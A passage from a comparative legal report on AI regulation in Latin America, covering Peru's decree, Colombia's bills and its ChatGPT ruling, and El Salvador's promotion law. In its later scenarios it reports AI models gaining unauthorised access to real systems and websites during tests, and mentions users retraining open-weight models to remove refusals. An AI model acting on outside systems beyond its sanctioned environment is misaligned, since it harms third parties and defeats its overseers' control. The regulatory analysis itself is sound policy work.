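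The decree contains no fines. Under Peru's administrative procedure law, only a statute can give an agency the power to punish, and Law 31814 doesn't give any agency that power. Aynosa (2026), in *IA y regulación en Perú*, tells companies that they could face fines and the suspension of their AI operations, but any such penalty would have to come from another law. The data protection authority can fine a bank that trains its credit model on customers' data without a legal basis, but it is unclear who could punish a bank whose only failure is keeping no record of how the model works.

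### General-purpose models and developers abroad

Neither Law 31814 nor the decree has rules for general-purpose models. They set no computation threshold, create no systemic-risk category and do not require tests of what a model can do. The law does define AI as an "emerging general-purpose technology", but the phrase describes the whole field. A public chatbot would normally count as acceptable risk.

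Article 24 also has a catch-all clause that could apply to advanced agents. It treats a use as high risk if the use both endangers life, physical safety or fundamental rights and is highly complex for humans to supervise. A factory that let an agent run dangerous machinery for days, faster than its staff could follow, would probably meet this test. This is the closest the regulation comes to a capability trigger, because the difficulty of supervision depends partly on the system itself. But the clause classifies uses, so it would not apply to a model that nobody has yet used for anything dangerous.

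The decree also has no pre-market exemption. It excludes personal use and, on certain conditions, national defence and security. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, programs or trains an AI system, so a Peruvian laboratory would be a developer before it released anything. Whatever the risk tier, developers must have policies on security, privacy and transparency, and must educate their staff about risks. For a general-purpose chatbot outside the listed sectors, these duties would presumably start in September 2029.

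A foreign developer with no office in Peru has no clear duty. Article 3 covers private organisations that belong to the "National Digital Transformation System" and doesn't mention companies abroad. The SGTD could argue that a laboratory selling to Peruvian hospitals has joined that system. The more natural reading is that it hasn't, since the EU and the drafters of Chile's Boric bill expressly included foreign providers when they wanted to cover them. A 2025 bill by congresswoman Medina Hermosilla would add an article on scope to Law 31814, but that article begins with the same categories as the decree.

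### A hospital builds a triage tool

Suppose a large private hospital in Lima builds a tool on a foreign AI lab's model, accessed through an API. The tool reads nurses' notes on arriving patients and suggests who should see a doctor first. Article 24 expressly includes setting priorities in medical emergencies among high-risk uses. The hospital is the tool's deployer and, because it designed the tool, probably also its developer.

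Since 10 September 2026, the hospital has had to tell patients what the tool does. The decree's definition of a user includes people who interact with a system passively, so it should cover a patient who never touches the screen. If the tool puts a man with chest pain at the back of the queue, he is entitled to an explanation of the main factors. Nurses must be able to overrule the ranking, and the hospital must train them not to be swayed by it, which will be difficult when many patients are waiting and the tool is usually right.

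The hospital will also struggle to complete its record. It can describe its instructions to the model and its tests on old cases, but it doesn't know what data the laboratory used for training or why the model ranks one patient above another. The EU AI Act and Brazil's Senate text would require the laboratory to help. The Peruvian decree gives the same duties to "the developer or deployer" without dividing them or requiring either to inform the other, so the hospital has to get the information through its contract or leave gaps in the record.

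The laboratory might then update the model, and the tool might start to underrate symptoms that Quechua speakers describe in Spanish. No clause requires the laboratory to warn the hospital. The SGTD could ask both for information but could not fine either for refusing. A patient harmed by a resulting delay in care could seek damages from the hospital, which may not know that the model changed.

A public hospital would have to complete an impact assessment before using the tool, which might reveal the problem with Quechua speakers if the hospital tested for it. This duty already applies to hospitals run by the Health Ministry, while those in the social health insurance system have until September 2027. A small private clinic also has until then to meet its own duties and would never have to assess the tool, although the danger to patients is the same in all three.

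### The first year

Most of the visible activity in 2026 was within the government. In May it approved a national AI strategy for 2026–2030, which applies to public bodies and which companies can use as a reference, according to *Peru* (2026), a report by the state news agency Andina. The tax authority, SUNAT, adopted an AI policy, citing the decree's requirement that every public body have one. A database at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes lists two more policies. The pension office's policy is similar, applies to all its staff and includes a management system for AI, and the energy regulator's policy is mandatory.

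More detailed guidance is important because the decree leaves much open. It gave the SGTD 180 working days, until about June 2026, to approve ethics guidelines, but set no deadline for the guidelines on algorithmic transparency or the rules for impact assessments.

The state's own use of AI is also disputed. Rosales Diaz (2026) reports in *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores* that experts disagree about whether current law allows Indecopi to use AI in proceedings that can end in penalties. Indecopi is also one of the agencies that receive complaints about other people's AI.

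The rules began to apply to the first private companies on 10 September. *Las empresas en Perú frente a la IA* (Morales Cáceres, 2026) predicted that the deadline would give companies' data protection officers a larger role. *Habrá más control a créditos bancarios que se otorguen con IA* (Ramirez Huancayo, 2026) told bank customers to expect more control over loans granted with AI. As of early December, no authority appears to have punished a company for breaching the AI rules, but they had applied to private companies for less than three months.

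The executive may be able to strengthen the rules itself. It has asked Congress for power to legislate on subjects including cybersecurity and digital governance, according to *Tablero digital 2026* (Montezuma, 2026). Decrees made under such a delegation have the same rank as statutes, so they could create the missing penalties if Congress defined the delegated subjects broadly enough.

### Many bills and one working law

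Smart counted 17 Peruvian AI initiatives up to January 2025, nine of them from one party, Perú Libre. He describes them as fragmented, often overlapping and rarely put to public consultation. One would have required every public body to use AI to improve its services, without any safeguards. Another proposed using AI to find stolen or altered number plates but did not address human rights.

Newer bills mostly fit his description. Correo's *Congreso plantea sancionar con hasta 10 años de cárcel los contenidos creados* (2026) reports on one that would set prison terms of up to ten years for making deepfakes without consent. Reymundo Mercado's bill (2025) would add traceability to the aims of Law 31814. Ugarte Mamani's bill, *Ley que modifica el artículo 4 de la Ley 31814*, calls for "progressive and collaborative" implementation, which the phased timetable already partly provides. In October,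 Gestión's *Congreso evalúa propuesta para incorporar inteligencia artificial en los colegios* (2026) reported a proposal to teach AI in schools from 2028.

But Smart's search ended before the decree appeared, and he judged Law 31814 by its text alone. There is a good case for passing a modest law and improving it with experience. Brazil's bill would give people stronger rights, but nobody can use them yet, while a patient in Lima can already ask why a triage tool ranked her last. Applying a law also shows legislators which parts don't work. A bill written after the decree, in the files of the Congreso de la República, would make breaches of Law 31814 and its regulation punishable under each sector's rules. That would fix the regulation's main weakness, though a company without a sector regulator might still escape punishment.

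The case depends on the state applying the law and recording the results. León Pacheco (2025), in *IA en el Perú*, a report for the digital rights group Hiperderecho, says that Peru won the regional "race" to regulate AI before its public bodies had the data to use the technology well. A government assessment rated their data management at 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5. The decree provides no extra money, and it relies on data governance officers to help prevent bias, though only 11% of ministries had one in 2025. Under these conditions, a law can remain in force for years while public bodies do little more than adopt similar policies, and having one can make Congress less willing to write a better law.

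The SGTD must report to Congress's science committee by the end of each March on the country's AI services and strategy. The 2027 report will be the first since companies came under the rules. If the SGTD includes the complaints it received, the cases it referred and what happened to them, legislators across the region could learn about hospitals, banks and ministries. They would learn very little about how foreign laboratories respond to regulation, because the decree gives those laboratories no clear duties.

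## Colombia, Argentina, Mexico and El Salvador: risk-based bills, scattered bills and a promotion law

Peru's Congress passed a law to promote AI and left the executive to add risk tiers. El Salvador's 2025 law goes further in promoting AI and protects registered developers from some lawsuits. In Colombia, Congress has twice let a risk-based government bill expire, but the Constitutional Court has used the right to due process to set rules for judges who consult ChatGPT. Argentina and Mexico have many bills and no general AI law.

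### Colombia's tiers

President Gustavo Petro's government filed its first AI bill, PL 442, on 7 May 2025. MinTIC y MinCiencias' *Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025), a summary by the technology and science ministries, lists the bill's aims as protecting people's rights, preventing risks and driving innovation. The bill lapsed when the session ended six weeks later.

The science minister filed a new version on 28 July, according to *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley No. 043* (Florez Porras and Montaño Arizala, 2025), a report by two members of Congress for the first debate. This version, numbered 043 in the Senate and 324 in the Chamber, merged more than thirteen earlier initiatives. Minciencias' *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (2025) describes the bill's approach as adaptive and centred on managing risk, guaranteeing rights and strengthening scientific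 capacity.

Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* (2026) compares the bill's tiers to a traffic light. Red covered manipulation people do not notice, social scoring, and real-time facial recognition in public unless a judge authorised it for an urgent case, such as a missing person. Amber covered hiring, state subsidies, predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and investigations by police and prosecutors, all under strict supervision. Everything else was green, and companies mainly had to disclose that they were using AI.

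The bill's rule on facial recognition was stricter than Peru's. The bill was more lenient than Brazil's Senate text on predicting crime, because it would have allowed predictions of reoffending under supervision.

The green tier included customer service chatbots and translation tools, so a general-purpose model offered to the public would probably have fallen in that tier too. The bill does not appear to have set duties based on a model's capabilities or separate duties for general-purpose models.

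A duty to disclose AI use can also fail to stop some viewers from being misled. The journalist Camilo Andrés García found a Facebook page that had published 1,146 AI-made videos since September 2025, with invented reporters and witnesses, and had collected 384.5 million views. Fifty of the videos mentioned Abelardo de la Espriella, Colombia's new president, and all fifty favoured his government. García did not identify who ran the page or link it to the government. Facebook had labelled the videos as AI content, but some viewers commented as if the events were real.

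The Science Ministry would have led the new supervisory authority, with advice from a council of unpaid experts. Like Peru's digital government secretariat, the ministry would have supervised a technology that it also had to promote.

In September 2025 Petro sent Congress an urgency message, which under the constitution gives a chamber 30 days to decide on a bill. A joint working group met at least three times, and in December a senator from Petro's coalition said there was already consensus on the bill. The bill expired on 19 June 2026, one day before the session closed. Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley para la Inteligencia*, complains that Congress let it expire without a debate or a vote.

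Within a month, legislators had at least three new general proposals. A lawyer quoted in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) said that one of them, PL 025 of 2026, repeats most of the expired text and adds principles on local knowledge and free competition. The bill has to go through every debate from the beginning. Another lawyer told the magazine that De la Espriella's government would probably not support it as it stands because of its possible effects on the industry. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed any of the new bills.

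### A judge puts questions to ChatGPT

Meanwhile, the Constitutional Court had dealt with a case involving a general-purpose model without any AI statute. A mother, whom the Court calls Blanca, had sued her autistic son's health insurer through a *tutela*, a fast constitutional action that protects fundamental rights. She wanted the insurer to stop charging fees for his care, pay for transport to his therapy and guarantee comprehensive treatment.

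In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the labour judge who heard the appeal asked it legal questions about autistic children's right to health, including whether they are exempt from fees for therapy. He copied the questions and answers into the reasons for his judgment (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024).

Three members of the Constitutional Court reviewed the case in Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), issued on 2 August 2024. According to Lexir's *IA en procesos judiciales de tutela* (2024), they were concerned with whether the judge had really made the final decision. Due process entitles people to a competent human judge, reasons, and a decision based on lawful evidence. A judge who lets software do the reasoning denies them all of this, even if the outcome is correct.

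The Court therefore asked whether ChatGPT had replaced the judge's reasoning. It found no breach of due process, because he had reached his conclusion and justified it from the law and precedents before he used the chatbot. *La sentenza T-323/2024*, an Italian commentary, reports the same outcome.

For future cases, the Court allows judges to use generative AI as support but not to interpret facts, weigh evidence or decide. It set out a dozen criteria, some of them quite general, such as suitability and continuous monitoring. The ones that would most affect a judge's daily work are these:

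- disclose the use of the tool and explain what it contributed;
- check its answers against reliable sources;
- protect the parties' personal data;
- take responsibility for the result and be able to justify it.

According to the ruling's headnotes, the Corte Constitucional ordered the boy's insurer to stop charging fees for his care and to authorise transport for him and a companion. It also urged judges and court staff to use AI in line with the court's criteria, and ordered the judiciary's governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to prepare guidance. According to the council's *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024), the sixth order concerned publicising the decision, and the council sent the ruling to judicial staff throughout the country in September 2024. It adopted guidelines that December.

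This is a very pure example of a rights-based rule. The test concerns the judge's own work, so the Court did not have to decide ChatGPT's risk tier or how capable it was. The rule therefore applies equally to the ChatGPT of 2023 and to a 2026 agent that can read a whole case file and draft the judgment. Article 29 of Colombia's constitution also guarantees due process in administrative proceedings, so an agency that let a chatbot decide on a fine should face the same test, but a private bank that let one refuse someone a loan would not.

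The main weakness of the duty of disclosure is that it depends on judges' honesty. The Court could examine this judge's use of ChatGPT because he had copied the conversation into his judgment. If another judge signs a draft written by a chatbot without disclosing it, the parties will rarely be able to prove where the reasoning came from.

Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs such a judgment or the maker of the AI is responsible for an error in it. Under the Court's criteria, the judge is responsible. This is sensible for the parties, who can appeal against a judgment but would struggle to sue a company in California. But the ruling places no duties on OpenAI. If an update made ChatGPT invent more precedents, each Colombian judge would have to discover this separately.

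### What El Salvador offers developers

El Salvador's legislature approved the *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, 2025), Decree 234, on 26 February 2025. Bukele's government had proposed the law, which aims to promote technological progress and economic growth. It promises laboratories, training, renewable energy and help with international patents. Its main incentives are legal protections. It contains no tax breaks, which come from a separate 2023 law on technology companies.

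Both Salvadorans and foreigners can develop AI without a licence. To get the protections, they must join a national register kept by the National AI Agency (ANIA), which the decree created. Registration is the only requirement for projects that use only public or proprietary data and are not meant for commercial use or the general public. Developers working with public institutions or in regulated sectors must also follow technical security rules.

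Article 19 gives registered developers and operators (the decree's word for deployers) five safeguards, provided that they follow the technical rules that apply to them:

- Authorities should avoid court orders that limit the use of publicly available data for research or training, if the use respects privacy and intellectual property.
- Research, experiments and tests create no liability, even for errors and unwanted consequences, unless the system is deployed commercially or directly interferes with its users' rights.
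- Developers and operators are not liable for other people's misuse of their tools if they can show reasonable efforts to meet standards of safety, ethics and operation.
- Exporters of AI are not liable for its use abroad if they comply with export law and international agreements.
- Licences must not unduly restrict others from reusing, analysing or improving AI, including model weights.

Article 28 gives the decree priority over other laws, except those on cybersecurity and personal data. The safeguards therefore appear to override the Civil Code's ordinary rules on damages.

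The third safeguard is important but narrower than full immunity, because it covers only misuse. If fraudsters use a company's voice generator to impersonate a bank's customers, the company can escape liability by showing reasonable efforts. But if a hospital uses a triage tool exactly as instructed and the tool ranks a dying patient last, the developer can still be liable under ordinary law.

The decree's research exemption may be too broad. Suppose an agent under test in San Salvador gets onto the internet and disables a hospital's computers. The laboratory could argue that it was only experimenting, that it had not deployed the agent commercially, and that the hospital's patients were not the agent's "users". A court could find that the test stopped being an experiment once the agent was operating on someone else's machines. The decree's wording does not clearly favour either side, and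 the exemption does not require laboratories to contain what they test.

### The rights and tiers in El Salvador's rules

Although its purpose is to promote AI, the decree gives people one strong right. Under Article 18, anyone who uses AI commercially, or to decide on access to rights or services, must tell the person affected whether AI made or drove the decision and give an understandable explanation. The person must also be able to challenge the decision before a competent human, who can confirm, change or reverse it. On paper, the loan applicant from Recife would have stronger protection under this decree than under Brazil's Senate text.

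In August 2025 the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial issued its implementing rules, *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025). They introduce something like a high-risk tier and also narrow the right.

| Subject | Decree 234 | ANIA's rules |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers compliance duties | Handling personal, confidential or restricted data | AI as the main factor in decisions on health, credit and insurance, public services, employment, or education and licensing; biometric identification in public spaces |
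| Notice to the person | Whenever AI made or drove the decision | Only for harmful decisions without meaningful human review, in seven areas and with exceptions |
| Challenge | Before a competent person who can reverse the decision | A way to challenge must exist, but guidance on human review is not binding |
| Licences | No undue limits on reuse | Reasonable limits on use are valid |

Operators in the listed areas must register, assess their system's impact and test it for bias. These duties are risk-based, though they are labelled differently. The employment entry applies only where no human exercises meaningful supervision, so employers can easily avoid it.

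The difference in the notice rule affects the loan applicant when a loan officer properly reviews the software's recommendation and then approves the refusal. ANIA's rules do not require the bank to tell her about the AI in that case, but the decree does, because it defines AI-driven decisions to include those made jointly with humans. A statute outranks an agency's rules, so she should be able to rely on Article 18 in court.

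Of the texts in force in these four countries, only ANIA's rules clearly name general-purpose models, and they do so mostly to exempt the providers. Companies do not have to register just because they offer models or APIs to others, and systems still in training do not have to be registered either. Developers must make reasonable efforts to design their systems responsibly, document known limitations and give operators instructions for safe use. Unlike Brazil's Senate text, the rules expressly do not require continuing support after that.

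Another principle makes it hard to act early, because duties apply only where "objective data" show a material risk that voluntary measures cannot reduce. For a new capability in a frontier system, such data might not exist until the first serious incident.

### What the shield means for open-weight models

Article 26 of the decree prohibits any restriction on the use, modification or development of open-source models and weights, as long as the use complies with Salvadoran law and international agreements. ANIA therefore probably could not make developers pass a safety test before they publish a model's weights unless the legislature passed a new law.

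The liability shield helps publishers of open-weight models more than companies that sell access through an API. An API company can monitor its customers and cut off those who misuse the model, so a court can set a high standard for its "reasonable efforts". A developer who publishes the weights has no such control afterwards, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Most of the resulting harm will come from third parties, so a lawsuit would depend on what the developer did before publication.

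ANIA's rules define reasonable efforts as proportionate and commercially viable measures that a prudent company in the industry would take. If few publishers of open weights tested for dangerous capabilities, a developer that skipped this testing might still meet the standard. Certification under international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, also creates a presumption of compliance, much like the one critics of Chile's bill proposed.

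If a registered company in San Salvador published the weights of a coding model, and criminals abroad retrained it and used it to shut down a hospital in Guatemala, the company could rely on both the misuse and the export safeguards in a Salvadoran court. The hospital could sue in Guatemala, where judges would not have to apply either safeguard, but it might need a Salvadoran court's help to collect damages if all the company's assets were in El Salvador.

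The rule on licences could also affect safety. The decree bars private companies from unduly restricting the reuse of AI outputs, and some open-weight models have licences that forbid uses such as building weapons. Such a safety condition would probably be allowed, because ANIA's rules permit reasonable limits on use, but developers would have to defend it as reasonable.

### An agency that mostly promotes

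ANIA covers foreign companies that train or run a system on servers in El Salvador, or that deliberately offer services there and make the kinds of decisions listed in its rules. Being available online is not enough, so a Californian chatbot that Salvadorans use at home is outside the rules. A foreign laboratory that trained a model in a Salvadoran data centre would be covered.

The agency could learn very little about that model. It may ask only for high-level descriptions, statistics, performance figures and similar summaries. Its rules bar it from demanding source code, model architecture, weights or raw training data, or ordering an outside audit of them. Brazil's data protection authority has far more power to investigate, even without an AI law.

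When ANIA finds a breach, it starts with guidance and allows at least 60 days to fix the problem. It can then issue a formal notice, followed by an order. Only serious and repeated breaches go to other authorities. As Alegria explains in *Ginger Luckey Gaetz se incorpora como asesora de la Agencia IA* (2026), ANIA both promotes and supervises AI, and can report suspected breaches to the competent institutions. Neither the decree nor the rules set fines. ANIA can skip the guidance, notice and order and take proportionate emergency measures if there is a clear and imminent danger of serious harm. This emergency power is its best tool against a frontier system, provided that someone notices the danger in time.

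El Salvador moved further towards promoting AI in 2026. *Renuncia el director de la Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Periódico Equilibrium, 2026) reports that the agency's director had resigned by early July to take another post connected with Bukele's plans. In September the legislature approved special rules for national AI and robotics projects, including data centres. *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* (Alegria, 2026) reports that public bodies can award contracts for these projects directly under certain conditions, and that ANIA decides which projects qualify. The agency may end up supervising systems that it chose and helped to build.

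Courts are beginning to fill some of the gaps. Colombia's Corte Suprema de Justicia (2026), for example, cited the decree's definition of AI in a constitutional decision that discussed how public bodies and judges use generative AI.

### The case for promotion first

The best argument for El Salvador's approach is that the country is too small for a strict law to make frontier models safer. It has about six million people and no developer of frontier models, and a foreign laboratory that disliked its rules could stay out of the market and lose very little. The same models would exist anyway. A strict law could also delay the clinics and banks that want to build on them, and give a small agency technical reports that nobody on its staff can assess. Attracting companies first would give the country engineers with the experience to regulate AI later.

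Some specialists in the region share part of this view. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* summarises an International Bar Association analysis in which lawyers warn that EU-style testing, documentation and incident reporting could strain regulators and smaller companies. The lawyers expect Latin America to gain more from AI in areas such as payments, healthcare and farming.

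This is a good reason not to impose heavy paperwork on small Salvadoran companies, but a much weaker reason for the liability shield. A government can leave companies largely unregulated and still let their victims sue, which requires no inspectors or technical staff. The shield moves the cost of some harms from developers to victims and gives developers less financial reason to prevent severe misuse.

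The argument also gets weaker if the policy succeeds in attracting large data centres and training runs, because the country will then have real influence over frontier systems but will already have promised their owners not to inspect them.

### Argentina's scattered bills

Argentine legislators introduced at least 14 AI bills between August 2023 and December 2024, by Smart's count. Several would change the criminal code to punish people who use AI for sexual violence, biometric identity theft or deepfakes. Others deal with consumers, education or the state's capacity, and some propose general frameworks. Smart finds that many imitate the EU AI Act or UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics without adapting them to Argentina's institutions, and that few of their principles would be enforceable.

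Argentina's consumer bill, 7045-D-2024, would make companies tell customers when they use AI. It would impose this duty on providers without creating a new right for customers, whereas Brazil's Senate text lets people go to court over the right to information itself. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Article 42 of Argentina's constitution already gives consumers a right to adequate and truthful information. A customer could argue that a company violated that right by hiding its use of AI. The bill would not help people outside a consumer relationship, for example when a city uses AI to check welfare recipients.

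The criminal bills would apply to people who make deepfakes but would not require model developers to prevent them. Neither group of bills imposes duties on developers based on what their models can do.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, in office since December 2023, has no interest in a European-style law and has promised light regulation to attract AI companies. A 2024 incentive regime offers tax benefits and 30 years of legal stability to large investments. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced plans for a data centre in Argentina that could cost up to US$25 billion. The government has also turned to AI for policing. In July 2024 the Security Ministry created a unit to predict future crimes by applying machine learning to past ones, before Congress had set any limits.

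Argentina appears to have no general AI law in December 2026. Bills there expire if neither chamber approves them by the end of the parliamentary year after the one in which they were introduced. Any of the 14 AI bills that had not passed a chamber by early 2026 would have to be reintroduced.

### Who can legislate on AI in Mexico

Mexico has to settle who may write a general AI law before it can pass one. Article 73 of the constitution lists the federal Congress's powers, which have not traditionally included AI, and Article 124 leaves all other powers to the states. Congress can regulate commerce, telecommunications and companies' use of personal data, so it could already impose many duties on AI developers. But a general law that also bound state police forces, schools and hospitals would be open to challenge.

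Legislators have therefore proposed adding AI to Article 73. An amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the members present in each chamber and the approval of a majority of the state legislatures. It would allow a single set of rules for the country, but the process causes delay, and the states can meanwhile legislate only on matters such as their criminal codes and their own public services. A state can ban sexual deepfakes and punish the people who make them, but 32 separate authorities could not sensibly supervise the same general-purpose model.

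In 2024 Ricardo Monreal, then a senator for the governing party, introduced a federal AI bill that is one of Mexico's most developed proposals. It borrowed the EU's risk tiers and made the Federal Telecommunications Institute the supervisor. Mexico has since abolished the institute, so any revival of the bill would need a different regulator. Mexico appears to have no general AI law in force as of early December 2026. Until Congress passes one, its existing power over commerce is the firmest federal basis for duties on frontier developers, and that power does not depend on amending Article 73.

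## Four AI risks run through the Latin American texts

### What the texts have in common

Smart mapped 77 AI initiatives in 11 countries and closely studied the 53 from Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru. He searched official congressional databases for the term "inteligencia artificial" up to 21 January 2025, leaving out resolutions and declarations. For each bill he recorded details including who sponsored it, whether it cited human rights standards, and whether it let people find out about automated decisions or contest them.

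Smart found that the bills borrow heavily from the EU AI Act, UNESCO and the OECD, usually without adapting the rules to local institutions, and that they mention human rights more often than they provide ways to enforce them. The four countries also share a concern about digital violence against women, which he considers more distinctive of the region. Brazil's Law 15.123 of April 2025, for example, raises the penalty for psychological violence against women when the offender uses AI. Legislators evidently act when a harm has recognisable victims, but many of the dangers of frontier systems have no such victims until it is too late.

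Smart discusses the Brazilian Senate's changes to PL 2338, but he describes the version of Chile's main bill that the Boric government introduced. A keyword search also can't find the older data protection and consumer laws that Brazilian authorities used against Meta and X. His list of features omits whether a bill covers general-purpose models. To compare the texts on that point, it helps to ask what triggers a duty, when it applies, whom it binds and what an affected person can do.

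| Text | Trigger | Timing | Party bound | Remedy for an affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Senate text | A listed use; for general-purpose and generative systems, potential effects on fundamental rights | Before and after release, but not during closed tests | Developers and deployers | Court action, alone or as a group; explanation and review if the system is high risk |
| Chile's Chamber text | The threat a use poses to fundamental rights | Possibly from development onwards | Companies in Chile; perhaps only those foreign ones domiciled there | Existing data protection, consumer and civil law |
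| Peru's law and regulation | A listed use, or a dangerous use that is very hard to supervise | Bans since January 2026; other duties in stages until 2029 | Developers and deployers in Peru; no clear duty for those abroad | Explanation of some high-risk decisions; complaints to other agencies |
| El Salvador's decree and rules | Commercial use, or decisions on access to rights and services | Mostly once a system is in use | Mainly deployers; few duties for model providers | Explanation and human review; damages, subject to the liability shield |
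| Colombia's ruling on ChatGPT | A judge's use of generative AI | While the judge prepares a decision | Judges | A challenge to the judgment |
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Being a general-purpose model; more duties for high-impact capabilities | Before and after release; lawyers dispute whether tests count | Developers | Almost nothing against the developer |

The table omits Argentina and Mexico because neither has a general AI law or a single leading bill. In the other Latin American texts, nearly every trigger for regulation is a use of AI or an effect on someone's rights. Most of the duties that clearly apply fall on local companies and public bodies, although foreign developers know far more about what their models can do. Smart cites a count of foundation models released in 2023, with 109 from the United States and 20 from China.

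Four cases show how the Brazilian, Chilean, Peruvian and Salvadoran texts would work in practice.

### A chatbot that harms teenagers

Suppose a foreign company offers a companion chatbot, a program that acts like a friend. It keeps teenagers talking late into the night and discourages the unhappiest from confiding in their parents. Tens of thousands of minors in each country use it, and some are seriously harmed.

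A rights-based law should handle this case best, because the victims are identifiable, their conversations are evidence, and constitutions in the region already give children special protection. Brazil comes closest to doing so. The Senate text bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to induce harmful behaviour, and families could sue together. The consumer code already makes suppliers strictly liable for defective services. Under Law 15.211 of 2025, on children's safety online, services that minors are likely to use must also take measures against content that encourages self-harm. Smart describes another bill, PL 4532/2024, that would require warning labels and safety filters for interactive AI in sensitive areas such as health, but faults it for neglecting the prevention of psychological harm.

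In Chile the chatbot would probably count as limited risk, which brings little more than a duty to disclose. The ban on harmful manipulation might apply, but the bill gives families no new legal claim, so they would have to rely on consumer or civil law. Peru has banned manipulative systems since January 2026 but sets no fines for breaking the ban. Parents there could complain to the consumer agency, Indecopi, which can impose fines under the consumer code.

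El Salvador's right to an explanation would not help the teenagers, because the chatbot makes no decisions about them. The country's liability shield might not protect the company, since it covers other people's misuse and the teenagers used the product as the company intended. The company could reply that they broke its terms of service by lying about their age, but a court should reject that defence if the company knew that many of its users were children.

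Courts and regulators therefore rely mostly on existing consumer and child protection law in this case. That process is still slow, because each family sees one unhappy child and somebody has to connect the cases before a court or regulator can deal with the product.

### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose an AI developer's new model could give someone with modest training real help in making a biological weapon, but nobody has used it that way yet. Developers already prepare for this danger. In *Claude 4 You*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was releasing Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and measures against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took these steps voluntarily.

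Brazil's Senate text would require some of the same work. An attack would violate the rights to life and health, so the developer should conclude that its model carries systemic risk as the bill defines it. The developer would have to document its tests and any danger it could not remove. It could then release the model, because the Senate removed the article that required developers of generative systems to mitigate risks. The ANPD could argue that such a release breaches the general duty of safety, but it would first have to make rules defining that duty.

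In Chile, a regulator would have to rely on the improper-use clause, which is a weak basis for action because the law classifies uses. Peru's regulation also classifies uses, so it does not apply until someone uses the model.

El Salvador's rules help least before an attack, because they impose duties only where "objective data" show a material risk. After an attack, the developer could escape liability for the misuse by showing that it had made the efforts a prudent company in its industry would make. The safeguards that large laboratories have adopted could raise that standard, but a small developer would probably ask the court to compare it with other small developers.

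### An agent that acts on outside systems during a test

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic reported less serious cases in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

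Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the July incidents and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face the first enforcement test of the EU's rules. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The lawyers she cites think the Act's research exemption covers testing.

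The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. He regards the Act as product legislation, built around the moments when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research activities.

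The Commission's case is stronger on duties than on powers. A developer can assess and reduce risks long before it sells anything, and the Act expressly mentions risks that arise from development. But an order to withdraw a model from the market achieves nothing if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and now uses another. He suggests that regulators clarify what they can require instead, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem.

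A Brazilian regulator would face much the same dispute over the Senate text's exemption for testing before release. Some of the incidents Anthropic reported in October are harder to excuse as testing, because they happened during internal use of the model.

Chile's text defines "use" to include testing, so it would cover the incident most clearly if the research exemption in the original bill has been removed. Peru's regulation has no research exemption, but it places no clear duty on a laboratory abroad. El Salvador's decree protects experiments from liability even for unwanted consequences, and the laboratory would argue that this protection covers a breakout.

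A company whose computers the agent damaged might have more success than any of these regulators. The civil codes of Brazil and Peru impose strict liability for dangerous activities, even if the person responsible hasn't sold anything. By contrast, Gori notes that the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left the manufacturer's control against its will. A Peruvian judge would still have to decide that testing a hacking agent is a dangerous activity, which would be a reasonable conclusion.

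### Open weights that anyone can download

Suppose a foreign developer publishes the weights of a model with similar dangerous abilities, and people in all four countries download it on the same day. A clinic that builds a product on the model becomes a deployer and has the duties that apply to its use. Neither the Brazilian nor the Peruvian text covers a student who runs it at home for personal purposes. Someone who retrains the model to remove its refusals may count as a developer in both countries, but a person planning an attack will not file the required documents.

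Only the developer could have prevented all this, and only before publication, because no regulator can recall copies that are already on thousands of private computers. Brazil's Senate text covers models that developers release under free licences for commercial purposes, but it requires documents rather than safe results. Chile and Peru have no rule on publishing weights, and El Salvador forbids restrictions on open-source models whose use complies with the law.

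There are good reasons not to restrict most open models. Smart's main theme is the region's dependence on foreign technology, and a model that a Peruvian university can inspect and adapt to Quechua reduces that dependence. A hospital can also run an open model on its own servers without sending patients' records abroad. A rule about dangerous weights therefore has to be narrow enough to allow these uses.

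### Can rights prevent a catastrophe?

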